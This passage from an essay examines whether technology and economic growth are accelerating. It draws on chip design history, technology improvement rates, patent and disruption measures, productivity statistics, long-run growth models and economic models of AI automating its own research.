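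Chip designers avoided it mainly by describing chips in code and leaving the individual transistors to software. Eremenko, who ran META, calls this abstraction. He says aircraft engineers still handle every component individually, as they did a century ago.

Abstraction works only if a part behaves predictably wherever an engineer puts it. Daniel Whitney of MIT argued in the 1990s that mechanical design would never resemble chip design for this reason. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) summarizes his argument. A chip mainly processes information, while an engine or a gearbox has to carry power. Engineers must match each part to the next to transfer power efficiently, so they can't design the two separately. They also give one part several jobs to save weight, and a change that helps with one job can hurt another. Dealing with side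 effects such as waste heat and corrosion can take up much of the remaining effort.

This also makes simulation harder. A chip simulator deals mostly with electrical signals and heat, but a jet engine simulator must also account for how parts move, bend and wear out, and for the effects of the wing, the weather and bird strikes. Engineers therefore discover many problems only when they test the assembled machine. On NASA's Mariner spacecraft of the 1960s, requests for design changes peaked after the official date for freezing the design. Simulation is even harder for drug companies, because no model of the human body is good enough to replace trials in patients.

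Chip designers also benefit from reusing libraries of tested gates. A library is expensive to create, but engineers can use it in a very large number of chips. New airliner models are rare, and their makers expect each one to justify its own costs. Eremenko considers the lack of a similar library for aircraft the biggest obstacle to designing them the way engineers design chips.

META tried to remove that obstacle. In 2011 Eremenko and Wiedenman estimated that an infantry vehicle would need a library of more than 70,000 parts. DARPA's *Adaptive Vehicle Make Overview* describes a library of more than 1,000 components, working design tools, and a test rig that engineers had designed with those tools. DARPA began handing the work over to a manufacturing institute in early 2014.

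The most specific figures for META's potential come from a simulation of project management. In *Future of Systems Engineering*, de Weck (2015) modelled a project with 3,000 requirements, which took 70 months with conventional methods and about 16 months with META's. The cost fell much less, from $52 million to $31.5 million, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the library. The model assumed that the library covered half of the design and that engineers caught 70% of problems early. META had to achieve both, and the simulation can't show that it would because it assumes them.

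Whitney's "never" may still be too strong. Eremenko sees the modelling problems as difficult but solvable, and he tried again at Airbus and United Technologies, which makes jet engines. By 2019, after three attempts, he thought the method was still five to ten years from industrial use.

### Software and machine-checked proofs

IDA finds that software developers' hourly productivity improved much less than that of hardware designers over about 30 years, even though software seems to have every advantage that chips have. Programmers work with layers of abstraction, they can copy code for nothing, and they can test a program by running it.

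Part of this difference may come from how people count output. A chip designer who reuses a block often gets credit for every transistor in it, while a programmer who calls an existing function gets credit for one line, however much code the function contains. If companies counted software the same way as chips, its productivity would probably look far higher.

In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, and a proof-checking program confirms each step. This makes verification a cleaner case, because a proof either passes or doesn't. The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel (the part of an operating system that controls everything else). Its proof took 20 person-years, nine of which went into general tools and methods. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C code, so the team verified only about 435 lines per person-year.

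In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its model Claude had written machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. The checker applies the same standard to AI-written and human-written proofs, so Claude's proofs are just as reliable.

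But the proofs for the 123 libraries establish less about each program than the seL4 proof does. The seL4 proof covers the kernel's whole behaviour, showing that the code does what its specification describes on any input. The library proofs cover chosen security properties. For example, the proofs for one RISC-V library show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Proofs like these don't rule out other errors, such as a sorting program putting a list in the wrong order.

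Multiplying 123 by 20 therefore doesn't show that Claude did about 2,500 person-years of work. A fair comparison requires knowing how long experts take to prove the same limited properties. The speed-up is probably still very large, since few companies would have paid experts to verify so many libraries. However, it is a single jump so far, which can't show acceleration.

### From 3% to 65% a year

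Christopher Magee and colleagues at MIT measured how fast dozens of technologies themselves improve, whereas the comparison so far concerns the work of designing them. They use measures suited to each technology, such as how much music or video a dollar can send over the internet. Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, report improvement rates from 3.1% to 65% a year and describe the rates as "roughly time independent" within each technology.

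Basnet and Magee measure a technology's rate of improvement as the slope of a line on a logarithmic plot. By this measure, the slowest technology they studied takes about 22 years to double its performance, and the fastest takes about 13 months. Chips are near the fast end of this range, but they show the same kind of growth as the other technologies.

Basnet and Magee attribute the exponential shape to how people invent. Inventors mostly combine existing ideas, often by analogy. The Wright brothers, for example, compared flying to riding a bicycle, which the rider must actively balance. They got the idea of moving the wing tips from birds and the idea of twisting the wings from windmill vanes. Each successful combination adds an idea that others can use, so the stock of ideas grows roughly in proportion to its size. Basic science adds new ideas from outside, which keeps inventors from running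 out of combinations.

All technologies draw on this common stock, so something else must explain why they improve at different rates. Basnet and Magee propose two causes. The first is the number of interactions between components. If a part affects many others, an idea that improves it will often make something else worse, and engineers will have to reject the idea. Whitney's point about engines is the same, and here it is a proposed explanation for slow improvement.

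The other cause is how performance scales with the design parameter that engineers change. Suppose performance is Q = c × sᴬ, where s is that parameter and c and A are constants. The growth rate of Q is then A times the growth rate of s. A 10% improvement in s raises performance by 21% if A is 2, but by only about 5% if A is one half. Transistors have a favourable exponent because making them 30% narrower and 30% shorter fits about twice as many into the same area.

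This account fits the contrast between chips and engines well, but such an explanation is easy to construct after seeing the rates. A stricter test would measure interactions and scaling first and then predict a technology's rate, and Basnet and Magee call for independent tests of their predictions. Their explanation also starts from ideas rather than the number of researchers looking for them, which in chips had to rise 18-fold to keep growth steady.

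If the rates are constant, they are good evidence against a general acceleration of technology. Benson and Magee open their paper with the phrase "As technology continues to accelerate", but their constant rates don't support it. However, a slow acceleration can look like a constant rate in a few decades of noisy data. Nagy and colleagues found such an acceleration in six longer records of information technology, but no one has found a comparable one across technology in general.

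### Colliders, lasers and computers

Vladimir Shiltsev, a physicist at the American particle physics laboratory Fermilab, makes a similar comparison for scientific machines in *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* (2011). He calculates how many years each measure takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) and treats this number as an indicator of how difficult the problem is. The table converts some of his results into doubling times and yearly growth.

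| Measure | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the fastest computers | 1993–2010 | 1.1 years | 87% |
| Fusion performance | 1969–1999 | 1.7 years | 52% |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2009 | 1.9 years | 45% |
| Power of the strongest lasers | 1975–2000 | 2.3 years | 35% |
| Energy of particle accelerators | 1930–1990 | 3.6 years | 21% |
| Protons accelerated | 1960–2009 | 5.0 years | 15% |

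Fusion performance here combines the plasma's temperature, its density and how long it holds its heat. This measure grew faster than the number of transistors on a chip, yet no fusion plant sold electricity during that time. A technology can improve quickly and still not be useful if it starts far enough from its goal.

The rates also depend on money, as Shiltsev acknowledges. Some of his series stop well before 2011, so they can't show whether growth continued.

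His detailed record of Fermilab's Tevatron collider shows where the exponential growth comes from. Between 2001 and 2011, engineers made about 30 improvements that raised its rate of particle collisions 50-fold. Each improvement raised the rate by about 14% on average, and regular percentage gains compound into exponential growth.

But the growth slowed. The collision rate rose about fourfold a year during the start-up period to mid-2002, then 65% a year until 2007, and about 12% a year after that. Other colliders followed a similar course. Shiltsev attributes the slowdown to teams eventually running out of ideas for a given machine, or out of money. The energy of accelerators grew steadily for much longer because physicists kept building new kinds, each reaching two to seven times the energy of the one before.

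### Steady technologies with a faster average

Technology as a whole could accelerate even if each technology improved at a constant rate. Suppose people buy only two products, ovens that improve by 5% a year and computers that improve by 40%. The average rate of improvement, weighted by spending, would rise if people spent a larger share of their money on computers.

| Share of spending on computers | Average improvement per year |
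|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5% |
| 30% | 15.5% |
| 50% | 22.5% |
| 70% | 29.5% |

As spending shifts to computers, the average growth rate rises from 8.5% to 29.5%, even though neither ovens nor computers improve any faster than before. The average really does accelerate, but only until people spend everything on computers. It then stays at 40% unless a technology that improves even faster comes along.

The shift can also go the other way. If computers improve by 40% a year and competition passes the whole gain on to customers, the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 29% a year. Spending on computers then stays level only if customers buy 40% more computing each year. If they buy only 20% more, spending shrinks by about 14% a year. Unless spending on ovens shrinks just as fast, the average moves back toward 5%.

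## Do inventions and the whole economy show acceleration?

World output has grown at a rising rate over thousands of years. But since about 1970, productivity in rich countries has grown no faster than before. The evidence from patents is mixed because researchers disagree about which patents are important.

Broad measures can capture changes that studies of single technologies miss, such as a shift in spending toward fast-improving products or the creation of new fields.

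### Three waves of breakthrough patents

The simplest measure of invention is a count of patents. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Innovation Puzzle* (2024), American inventors received 50% more patents per head in the 2000s than in the 1950s. But patents differ enormously in importance, and citations from later patents are a poor guide to it. By 2018, a five-year-old's 2002 patent for a method of swinging on a swing had 11 citations, one more than Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent.

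Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, judge patents by their text instead. They use more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010. Software compares the wording of two patents and gives extra weight to terms that were rare when the earlier one appeared. Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", so a later patent that uses it counts as similar to Tesla's. Each pair gets a score from 0 (no terms in common) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions). The importance of a patent is then

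total similarity to patents of the next ten years ÷ total similarity to patents of the previous five years

A high ratio means that a patent resembles later patents more than earlier ones. Elias Howe's 1846 sewing machine patent had no close predecessors but sixteen close successors within five years. A 1990 General Motors patent for an alternating-current ignition system resembles many earlier patents as well as many later ones, so its ratio is lower.

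Kelly and colleagues subtract the average score for each year, because language changes over time, and call the top 10% of all patents breakthroughs. The number of breakthroughs per head rose in three waves:

| Wave | Main fields |
|---|---|
| 1870–1880 | Telephone, electric light, railways |
| 1920–1935 | Plastics and other chemicals, manufacturing |
| 1985 onwards | Computing, genetics, telecommunications |

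As a check, they scored about 250 famous patents. On average, these ranked above 74% of all patents by their method, compared with 54% by citations. Some important inventions still scored low, with pasteurization and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

Steady acceleration would not produce three waves with long lulls between them. Poets&Quants (2019) reports that Papanikolaou and his colleagues consider the latest wave comparable to the earlier booms, so even by this fairly optimistic measure, invention has only returned to its earlier high level. The data also end too early to show whether invention is accelerating now. A patent needs ten years of later patents to get a full score, so the last ones that qualify date from about 2000.

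### New words and missing references

In the St. Louis Fed article, the economist Aakash Kalyani measures a patent's creativity by its share of original terms. A patent about "cloud computing" counted as creative in 2007, when the term first appeared in patents, but later ones counted as derivative. By this measure, inventors produced about half as many creative patents per head in the 2000s as in the 1950s. Since total patents per head rose by 50%, the creative share must have fallen by about two-thirds.

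Productivity growth also roughly halved between those decades. Across all decades since the 1930s, the correlation between productivity growth and creative patents is 0.76, which is suggestive but rests on fewer than ten data points.

Kelly and colleagues find a boom after 1985, while Kalyani finds fewer creative patents than in the 1950s. These findings may differ partly because the methods measure different things. When companies suddenly file thousands of similar software patents, the early ones gain many successors and so rank as important under Kelly's method, a problem that Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. Kalyani's method doesn't count successors, but it can miss an excellent new machine if the inventor describes it in old words.

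Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used citations in a different way in a 2023 article in *Nature*. Their index is

CD = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later works that cite a paper but none of its references, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite only the references. If i is 6, j is 2 and k is 4, the index is 0.33. A paper that makes its predecessors irrelevant scores close to 1. The average index for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. For patents, it fell by roughly 80 to 90% between 1980 and 2010, depending on the field.

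Critics blame much of this decline on record-keeping. If a database lacks a paper's reference list, j and k are zero and the paper gets the maximum score of 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) counts 142,362 US patents from 1980 to 2010 with that score, and 78% of them have no references in the database. Such records become rarer over time, which pulls the average down.

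*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) adds that reference lists have grown longer. The more references a paper has, the more later works will cite at least one of them, so j and k rise and the index falls even if papers are as original as ever. The paper also cites a study of patent data, where early patents seem to have fewer references because the database leaves out the older patents they cite. Correcting for this greatly reduces the decline.

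A reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), defends the original result. It argues that the critics' data on papers contain far too many perfect scores, compared with 4.3% in the original data, and that the decline remains after controlling for missing references. The first argument does not apply to patents, because both sides use the same patent database, in which about 4.9% of records have perfect scores.

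The size of the fall therefore seems unreliable. Even if record-keeping explained all of it, the corrected index would be flat and would still show no acceleration. Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same while the total grew. That fits the evidence from chips that steady progress has required more and more researchers.

### Total factor productivity and the mid-century peak

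A patent counts as an invention even if nobody uses it. Total factor productivity (TFP) counts inventions only when they help an economy produce more. Economists often write output as

Y = A × Kᵅ × L¹⁻ᵅ

where K is capital, L is labour and α is capital's share of costs. A is TFP. Nobody can observe it directly, so statisticians calculate it as the growth in output that growth in capital and labour does not explain.

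In American private business outside farming, capital grew by 2.7% and labour by 1.1% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Their average growth, weighted by their shares of costs, was 1.7%, which implies that α is about 0.38. Output grew by 2.6%, which leaves 0.8% for TFP (the figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding).

This residual is a rough proxy for technology because it also includes economies of scale, better management and the movement of workers between industries. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* page shows it growing 3.9% in 2021 and falling 1.1% in 2022. Technology surely didn't advance that much one year and regress the next, so only averages over many years are informative.

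Those averages peaked in the middle of the twentieth century. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon finds that American TFP grew by about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by barely a third of that afterwards, apart from a revival around the turn of the century. He argues that electricity, running water and the car changed nearly every part of life and could do so only once. Digital technology has affected much less of what people buy. In *Economist Debate on Technological Progress*, Kiesling quotes Gordon's estimate that only about 7% of American consumer spending is related to audio, video or computers, while 70% goes on services such as rent, hospitals and haircuts. Kiesling replies that regulation, rather than a lack of technology, is holding back some of these services, including medical care and electricity.

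| Period | TFP growth per year | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0% | 2.2% |

Growth in the latest period is faster than in the one before it, but still only about half of Gordon's mid-century rate. Output per hour, which also rises when workers get more equipment, was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), revised up from a first estimate of 2.1%. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

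Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that AI has had a small effect on total productivity so far and that most of this recovery began before generative AI. The effect may be larger in some industries. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. For the economy as a whole, Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, finds that the largest change between the 2010s and the years since 2023 was in the contribution of equipment and software per worker to growth, which rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year. TFP growth improved only modestly.

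Even a very important invention may not raise the growth rate for long. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, give the example of the light bulb. Productivity grew faster while workplaces were installing electric light, then went back to growing at its old rate from a higher level. The electric dynamo raised growth for longer because it led to further inventions, including new factory layouts. As with a chain of S-curves, growth accelerates only if such inventions become bigger or more frequent.

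### Growth along a straight line

Gordon describes a slowdown from a normal rate of growth, but Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that there was no slowdown because growth was never exponential. If American TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That increase was 2.45% of TFP at first, but about 1.2% after 40 years, when TFP had nearly doubled. By 2025 it was about 0.8%, which happens to match the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measurement.

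Philippon imagines two forecasters in 1983 with the same data back to 1947. One uses an exponential model, which assumes growth by a constant percentage each year, and the other uses a linear model, which assumes growth by a constant amount. Both models fit the past about equally well, but by 2019 the exponential forecast is far too high, while the linear one is close. In data on 23 countries going back to 1890, the exponential model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30 to 60% larger than the linear model's.

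*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for the United States using a formal test. The test updates the probabilities of a linear and an exponential model according to how well each predicts TFP ten years ahead. Data up to 1960 can't distinguish between the two, but by 2022 the linear model's probability is close to 100%, even if the exponential was strongly favoured at the start. However, the test compares only these two models, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject a curve that bends upward more gently than the exponential.

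When TFP grows linearly, income per head rises by a larger amount each year, because companies find it worthwhile to install more capital as TFP rises. But the percentage growth rate of income per head falls toward zero.

The straight line also has breaks. Philippon finds one in the United States around 1930, after factories had adopted electricity on a large scale, and two in earlier British data, in the late 1600s and around 1830. The yearly gains were larger after each break. Nearly all of the upward bend in his long series comes from these few breaks, so his results don't rule out another one, but they suggest that the years between breaks are little help in predicting the next.

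### Free search engines and unmeasured software

A common objection is that economic statistics miss the main benefits of digital technology. A free search engine adds almost nothing to measured output, however useful it is. Statisticians also understate growth if they adjust prices too little for better quality. Andrew McAfee of MIT, who argued against Gordon in the debate Kiesling describes, similarly said that the benefits of digital technology are spread out and hard to capture in these statistics.

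These omissions are real, but they can explain a slowdown only if they have grown, because the statistics of 1950 were incomplete too. The timing also fits this explanation poorly, since productivity growth fell in the early 1970s, more than two decades before most people had heard of search engines.

Most estimates of the output missing from official statistics are too small to explain the slowdown in productivity growth. The economist Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that the slowdown after 2004 had reduced US output by about $3 trillion a year by 2015. The largest estimates of the internet's unmeasured value were only about a third of that. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered people money to give up Facebook, and estimated from their answers that counting its value would add 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth. That is a lot for one website, but TFP growth fell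 by more than one percentage point after 1970.

Some corrections lower estimates of growth. Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, point out that measured output also leaves out cooking, childcare and other unpaid household work. The value of household services fell from about 37% of American GDP in 1965 to 23% in 2017, as many women took paid jobs. GDP included the new paid work but not the decline in unpaid work, so it overstated growth.

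The strongest argument for a large error in measured productivity concerns how investment is counted. If a company spends $100 million on a factory, the official accounts record it as investment, but if it spends the same amount on developing an AI model, retraining staff and reorganizing its work, much of the money counts as an ordinary cost. Measured productivity is then too low while companies are investing and too high later, when they collect the benefits, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. A study in the International Productivity Monitor (2026) estimates that standard figures may understate American TFP growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year, with much smaller effects in Europe and Japan.

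Adding the full 1.6 points to the 1.0% of recent years would give 2.6%, well above Gordon's mid-century peak. This is the only correction here that could turn the slowdown into an acceleration, but there are good reasons not to apply it this way. The estimate is an upper limit, and a fair comparison would also correct the earlier period, since factories spent decades reorganizing around electric motors before productivity growth rose in the 1920s. Some of today's measured growth may also be the late benefit of software that companies paid for years ago.

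### Ten thousand years of world output

The longer record looks very different because growth before 1800 was so slow. The economic historian Angus Maddison published the best-known estimates in *The World Economy: Historical Statistics* (2003).

| Period | Growth in world output per year |
|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.01% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.15% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.32% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.93% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.11% |
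| 1913–1950 | 1.82% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.90% |
| 1973–2001 | 3.05% |

The world economy's percentage growth rate rose until 1973, with one interruption during the world wars and the Depression. At the 1500–1820 rate, the economy would take over 200 years to double, compared with less than 15 years at the 1950–1973 rate.

A simple feedback loop could produce this pattern. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population in *Science*. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and world population is a little over eight billion.

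David Roodman applied the idea to world output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The core of his model is

growth rate of output = s × Yᴮ

where Y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that a larger economy grows faster in percentage terms and reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman also added random shocks, so that a lucky or unlucky century changes the path of everything after it. Fitted to data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, B came out at about 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46%, and each doubling takes about a third less time than the last. If one takes 20 years, all the later ones together take only another 43.

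In Roodman's model, the median date at which economic output becomes infinite was 2047. He takes this as a sign that the model's feedback loop is unstable and that something outside the model has to stop it, not as a forecast of infinite output. When he added natural resources that the economy can use up, the model could also produce a collapse.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, fitted the same kind of data with a few separate exponentials in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). In his account, the growth rate is steady within each mode and jumps when the next one begins.

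| Growth mode | Time for the world economy to double |
|---|---|
| Hunting | about 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 900 years |
| Industry | about 15 years |

The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 60 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson suggested that another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to weeks. This is closer to an analogy than a forecast because it rests on only two earlier jumps, and Hanson himself called the evidence weak.

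The two models differ on the long stretches between revolutions. Roodman's implies that the growth rate rose gradually throughout the farming era, while Hanson's implies that it was constant. Ancient data are too poor to show which is right. Published estimates put world population at 1 to 10 million in 10,000 BCE and 170 to 400 million in the year 1, so the average doubling time could be anywhere from 1,200 to 2,400 years. Estimates of income per head are worse, because researchers often inferred income from population growth or assumed that people lived near subsistence. The historian Gregory Clark called all of Maddison's figures before 1820 fictions.

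Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), concludes that the evidence for a smooth acceleration before the Industrial Revolution is weak. That seems right, but the difference in growth rates between the farming and industrial eras is far too large for bad data to explain. Growth certainly sped up, though perhaps in only one or two large steps.

### Off the curve since about 1960

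The world economy no longer follows the hyperbolic curve, whichever model better fits the distant past. If it followed a smooth curve with Roodman's B that reached infinity in 2047, it would grow by almost 9% a year in 2026. Cowen and Southwood put recent growth at 3 to 4%.

They are still fairly optimistic about totals, arguing that world output grew at a rising rate until the 2008 financial crisis, even while growth per head slowed in rich countries. World growth has been much faster since 1950 than in the nineteenth century, but in Maddison's figures it peaked before 1973. Much of the growth since then has also come from countries such as China and India adopting existing technology, which has improved many lives but doesn't show that invention has sped up.

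New technology seems to spread faster than it used to. Cowen and Southwood cite average delays of 130 years before countries adopted the mechanical spindle, 46 years for the telegraph and 6 years for the internet. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the internet is too new for any country to have taken 130 years to adopt it. Even so, faster adoption brings the benefits of an invention sooner and temporarily raises growth, which makes the slowdown in rich countries more surprising.

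The most likely reason for the departure from the curve is that more output no longer brings a proportionate increase in the number of people who might have ideas. For most of history, people turned extra output into more children, but as countries grew rich, families had fewer. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%.

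## Why have computers that help design computers not caused an explosion already?

Better computers haven't caused an explosion because they have added too little to the research that improves them. People still make many of the decisions, factories take months to make chips, and research budgets grow far more slowly than transistor counts. But chip research has become harder only slowly. By the usual estimates, progress would accelerate if each doubling of chip technology raised research effort by more than about 14%, and machines that did the research could plausibly raise it that much.

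### Kurzweil's equations

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Kurzweil applies similar reasoning to ordinary computers in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He writes W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V for the computing power that a given amount of money buys:

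V = c₁ × W

growth of W per year = c₂ × V

Better knowledge gives faster computers, and faster computers add knowledge more quickly. Substituting the first equation into the second makes the yearly increase in W proportional to W itself, so W grows exponentially. In this model, the technology improves itself from the start, but its yearly percentage growth stays constant.

To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds the resources that people spend on computing, which also grow exponentially, and makes the percentage growth rate of knowledge proportional to them. Suppose knowledge at first doubles every four years and resources double every ten. After ten years, knowledge is growing fast enough to double every two years, and after twenty years, every year. This double exponential growth becomes extremely fast, but knowledge stays finite at every date. All of the acceleration comes from the growth in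 resources.

Kurzweil also considers a model in which W's yearly increase is proportional to W², so that W reaches infinity at a fixed date. He doubts this model because matter and energy are finite and because he thinks past data fit a double exponential. He also derives the double exponential from the idea that a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of its size, but that idea only loosely justifies an equation about designing computers.

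The larger problem is that Kurzweil's equations leave out the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Independent innovations do multiply one another's effects, which is why he calls his assumptions conservative, but the chip industry needed 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971 just to keep growth steady.

### The same brains with better tools

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects machine researchers to break the old trend. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls asking Kurzweil why his chart continued at the same pace after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks this reverses cause and effect. He argues that Moore's law has so far been the work of engineers with essentially the same brains,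 so faster engineers should produce a faster Moore's law.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a calculation he calls naive. As in Solomonoff's model, the researchers run on the computers they are improving, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 18 months, computer speed reaches infinity after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe these numbers, but he does believe progress would be much faster than the old trend. A mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be strange if such minds still needed 18 months to design the next generation of chips.

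Tim Tyler and others replied that engineers' speed was never constant, because their computers, software and shared knowledge kept improving while their brains stayed the same. Intel's chips also help people outside Intel who write design software, build other parts of computers or publish useful information, and Intel's engineers then benefit from that work. On this view, the trend already includes the feedback, so there is no reason to expect a break from it.

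Tyler is right that Moore's law doesn't show what unaided humans can do. Yudkowsky notes that engineers need computers to design a chip with two billion transistors. Anyone who treats the old trend as purely human and then adds the effect of computers counts some of that effect twice.

But Tyler's conclusion requires computers to keep roughly the same role in research. A faster computer does little for an engineer who spends most of the day deciding what to build, whereas a computer that can make those decisions removes the delay. The history of chip design gives Tyler some support, because computers took over much of the work after the 1970s and output per designer did not clearly accelerate. However, the work that computers did not take over may have limited how fast output grew.

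### Exponential inputs, linear chess ratings

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives a different reason why self-improvement might not cause an explosion in a post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. For more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, but the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line. Felten suggests that designing machines could be similar. Suppose the yearly improvement in a machine's intelligence I is proportional to log I. A machine with an intelligence of a million would then improve only twice as much per year as one with an intelligence of a thousand. Over a time T, intelligence would grow roughly as T × log T, which is barely faster than a straight line.

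Felten adds that people who expect a singularity have to explain why it hasn't happened yet. One explanation would be that computers' skill at designing machines grows only with the logarithm of computing power, but the chess example is weak evidence for this. Chess programs improved linearly on the Elo scale but exponentially in their odds of winning, and chess results don't show which scale better resembles skill at designing machines.

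Felten also counts better algorithms as an input to chess. In a self-improvement loop they would be the output, and by his own account they improved exponentially. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Rybka 3, a program that ran on an ordinary Intel processor with a fifth of the computing power of IBM's Deep Blue and was rated about 500 points higher.

Felten's argument also does not rule out growth faster than an exponential. He rejects it together with literally infinite growth, but growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, as in Ord's example of a quantity A that increases by A × log A each year.

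### The condition for acceleration

Economists often use a formula that includes both feedback and diminishing returns. If A is the level of a technology and R is research effort, then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If researchers duplicate some of each other's work, λ is less than 1. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the technology advances.

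Growth is steady when the rise in research effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty. In logarithms, this means that λ × (growth of R) = β × (growth of A). Rearranging gives the returns to research:

r = λ/β = growth of A ÷ growth of R

For Moore's law, Bloom and colleagues estimate that transistor counts grew 35% a year while research effort grew about 6.7% a year, so r is about 5. The number of transistors doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort.

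So far, R has come from outside the formula. To add the feedback loop, let research effort rise with the technology, in proportion to A^γ. If γ is 0, better technology doesn't help research at all. If γ is 1, research effort doubles whenever the technology does. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(γλ − β), so it rises as A rises if γλ is larger than β. Dividing both sides by β gives the condition for acceleration:

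γ × r > 1

If research effort rises in proportion to A, any r above 1 means acceleration. With the chip figures, γ only needs to exceed 0.067 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.19. This threshold is equivalent to the 14% figure from the study of research productivity. Each doubling took 14% more research than the last, so the next doubling arrives sooner if the technology itself raises research effort by more than 14%.

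| γ | Rise in research effort per doubling | Next doubling takes | Fifth doubling from now takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 0.1 | 7% | 2.1 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.19 | 14% | 2 years | 2 years |
| 0.5 | 41% | 1.6 years | 8 months |
| 1 | 100% | 1.1 years | 6 weeks |

The table assumes that the last doubling took two years and that λ is 1. With a smaller λ, doubling times change more slowly, but the border between slowing and accelerating stays at 0.19. Kurzweil's first model is exactly on the border, with both γ and r equal to 1.

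The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find thus also allows for an explosion once machines do the research. Chips are unusual in this respect. In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) use work by Bloom and colleagues to estimate r at 5 for Moore's law but only 0.32 for total factor productivity. For the economy as a whole, each 1% improvement in technology would have to raise research effort by about 3% for this loop to accelerate.

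Disputes about how much chip research grew don't change the result much. If effort rose 8-fold, as in the narrow estimate, r is about 7 and γ has to exceed 0.14 for an explosion. With the broad estimate of 26-fold, the threshold is 0.22. If critics are right that Bloom and colleagues exaggerated the rise in research effort, the threshold is lower and an explosion looks easier.

### Why automating a fifth of the work was not enough

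Davidson and colleagues give γ a concrete meaning. In their model, it is the share of research tasks that AI has taken over, and AI labour grows with the quality of both software and hardware. Ignoring every other feedback loop, growth would then explode once AI did more than a fifth of hardware research. With the other loops included, their condition is

0.5 × (general research) + 1 × (production) + 1 × (software research) + 5 × (hardware research) > 1

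where each bracket holds the share of that work that AI does. In a later simulation, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Under the 2025 condition, that combination adds up to about 1.3.

A threshold of one-fifth is suspiciously low. For decades, software has done far more than a fifth of the chip design steps that people did by hand in the 1970s. Taken literally, the model seems to predict that an explosion should have started long ago. Davidson and colleagues are modelling AI that replaces workers, not older design tools, but this history still suggests that the share of automated steps is a poor measure of γ.

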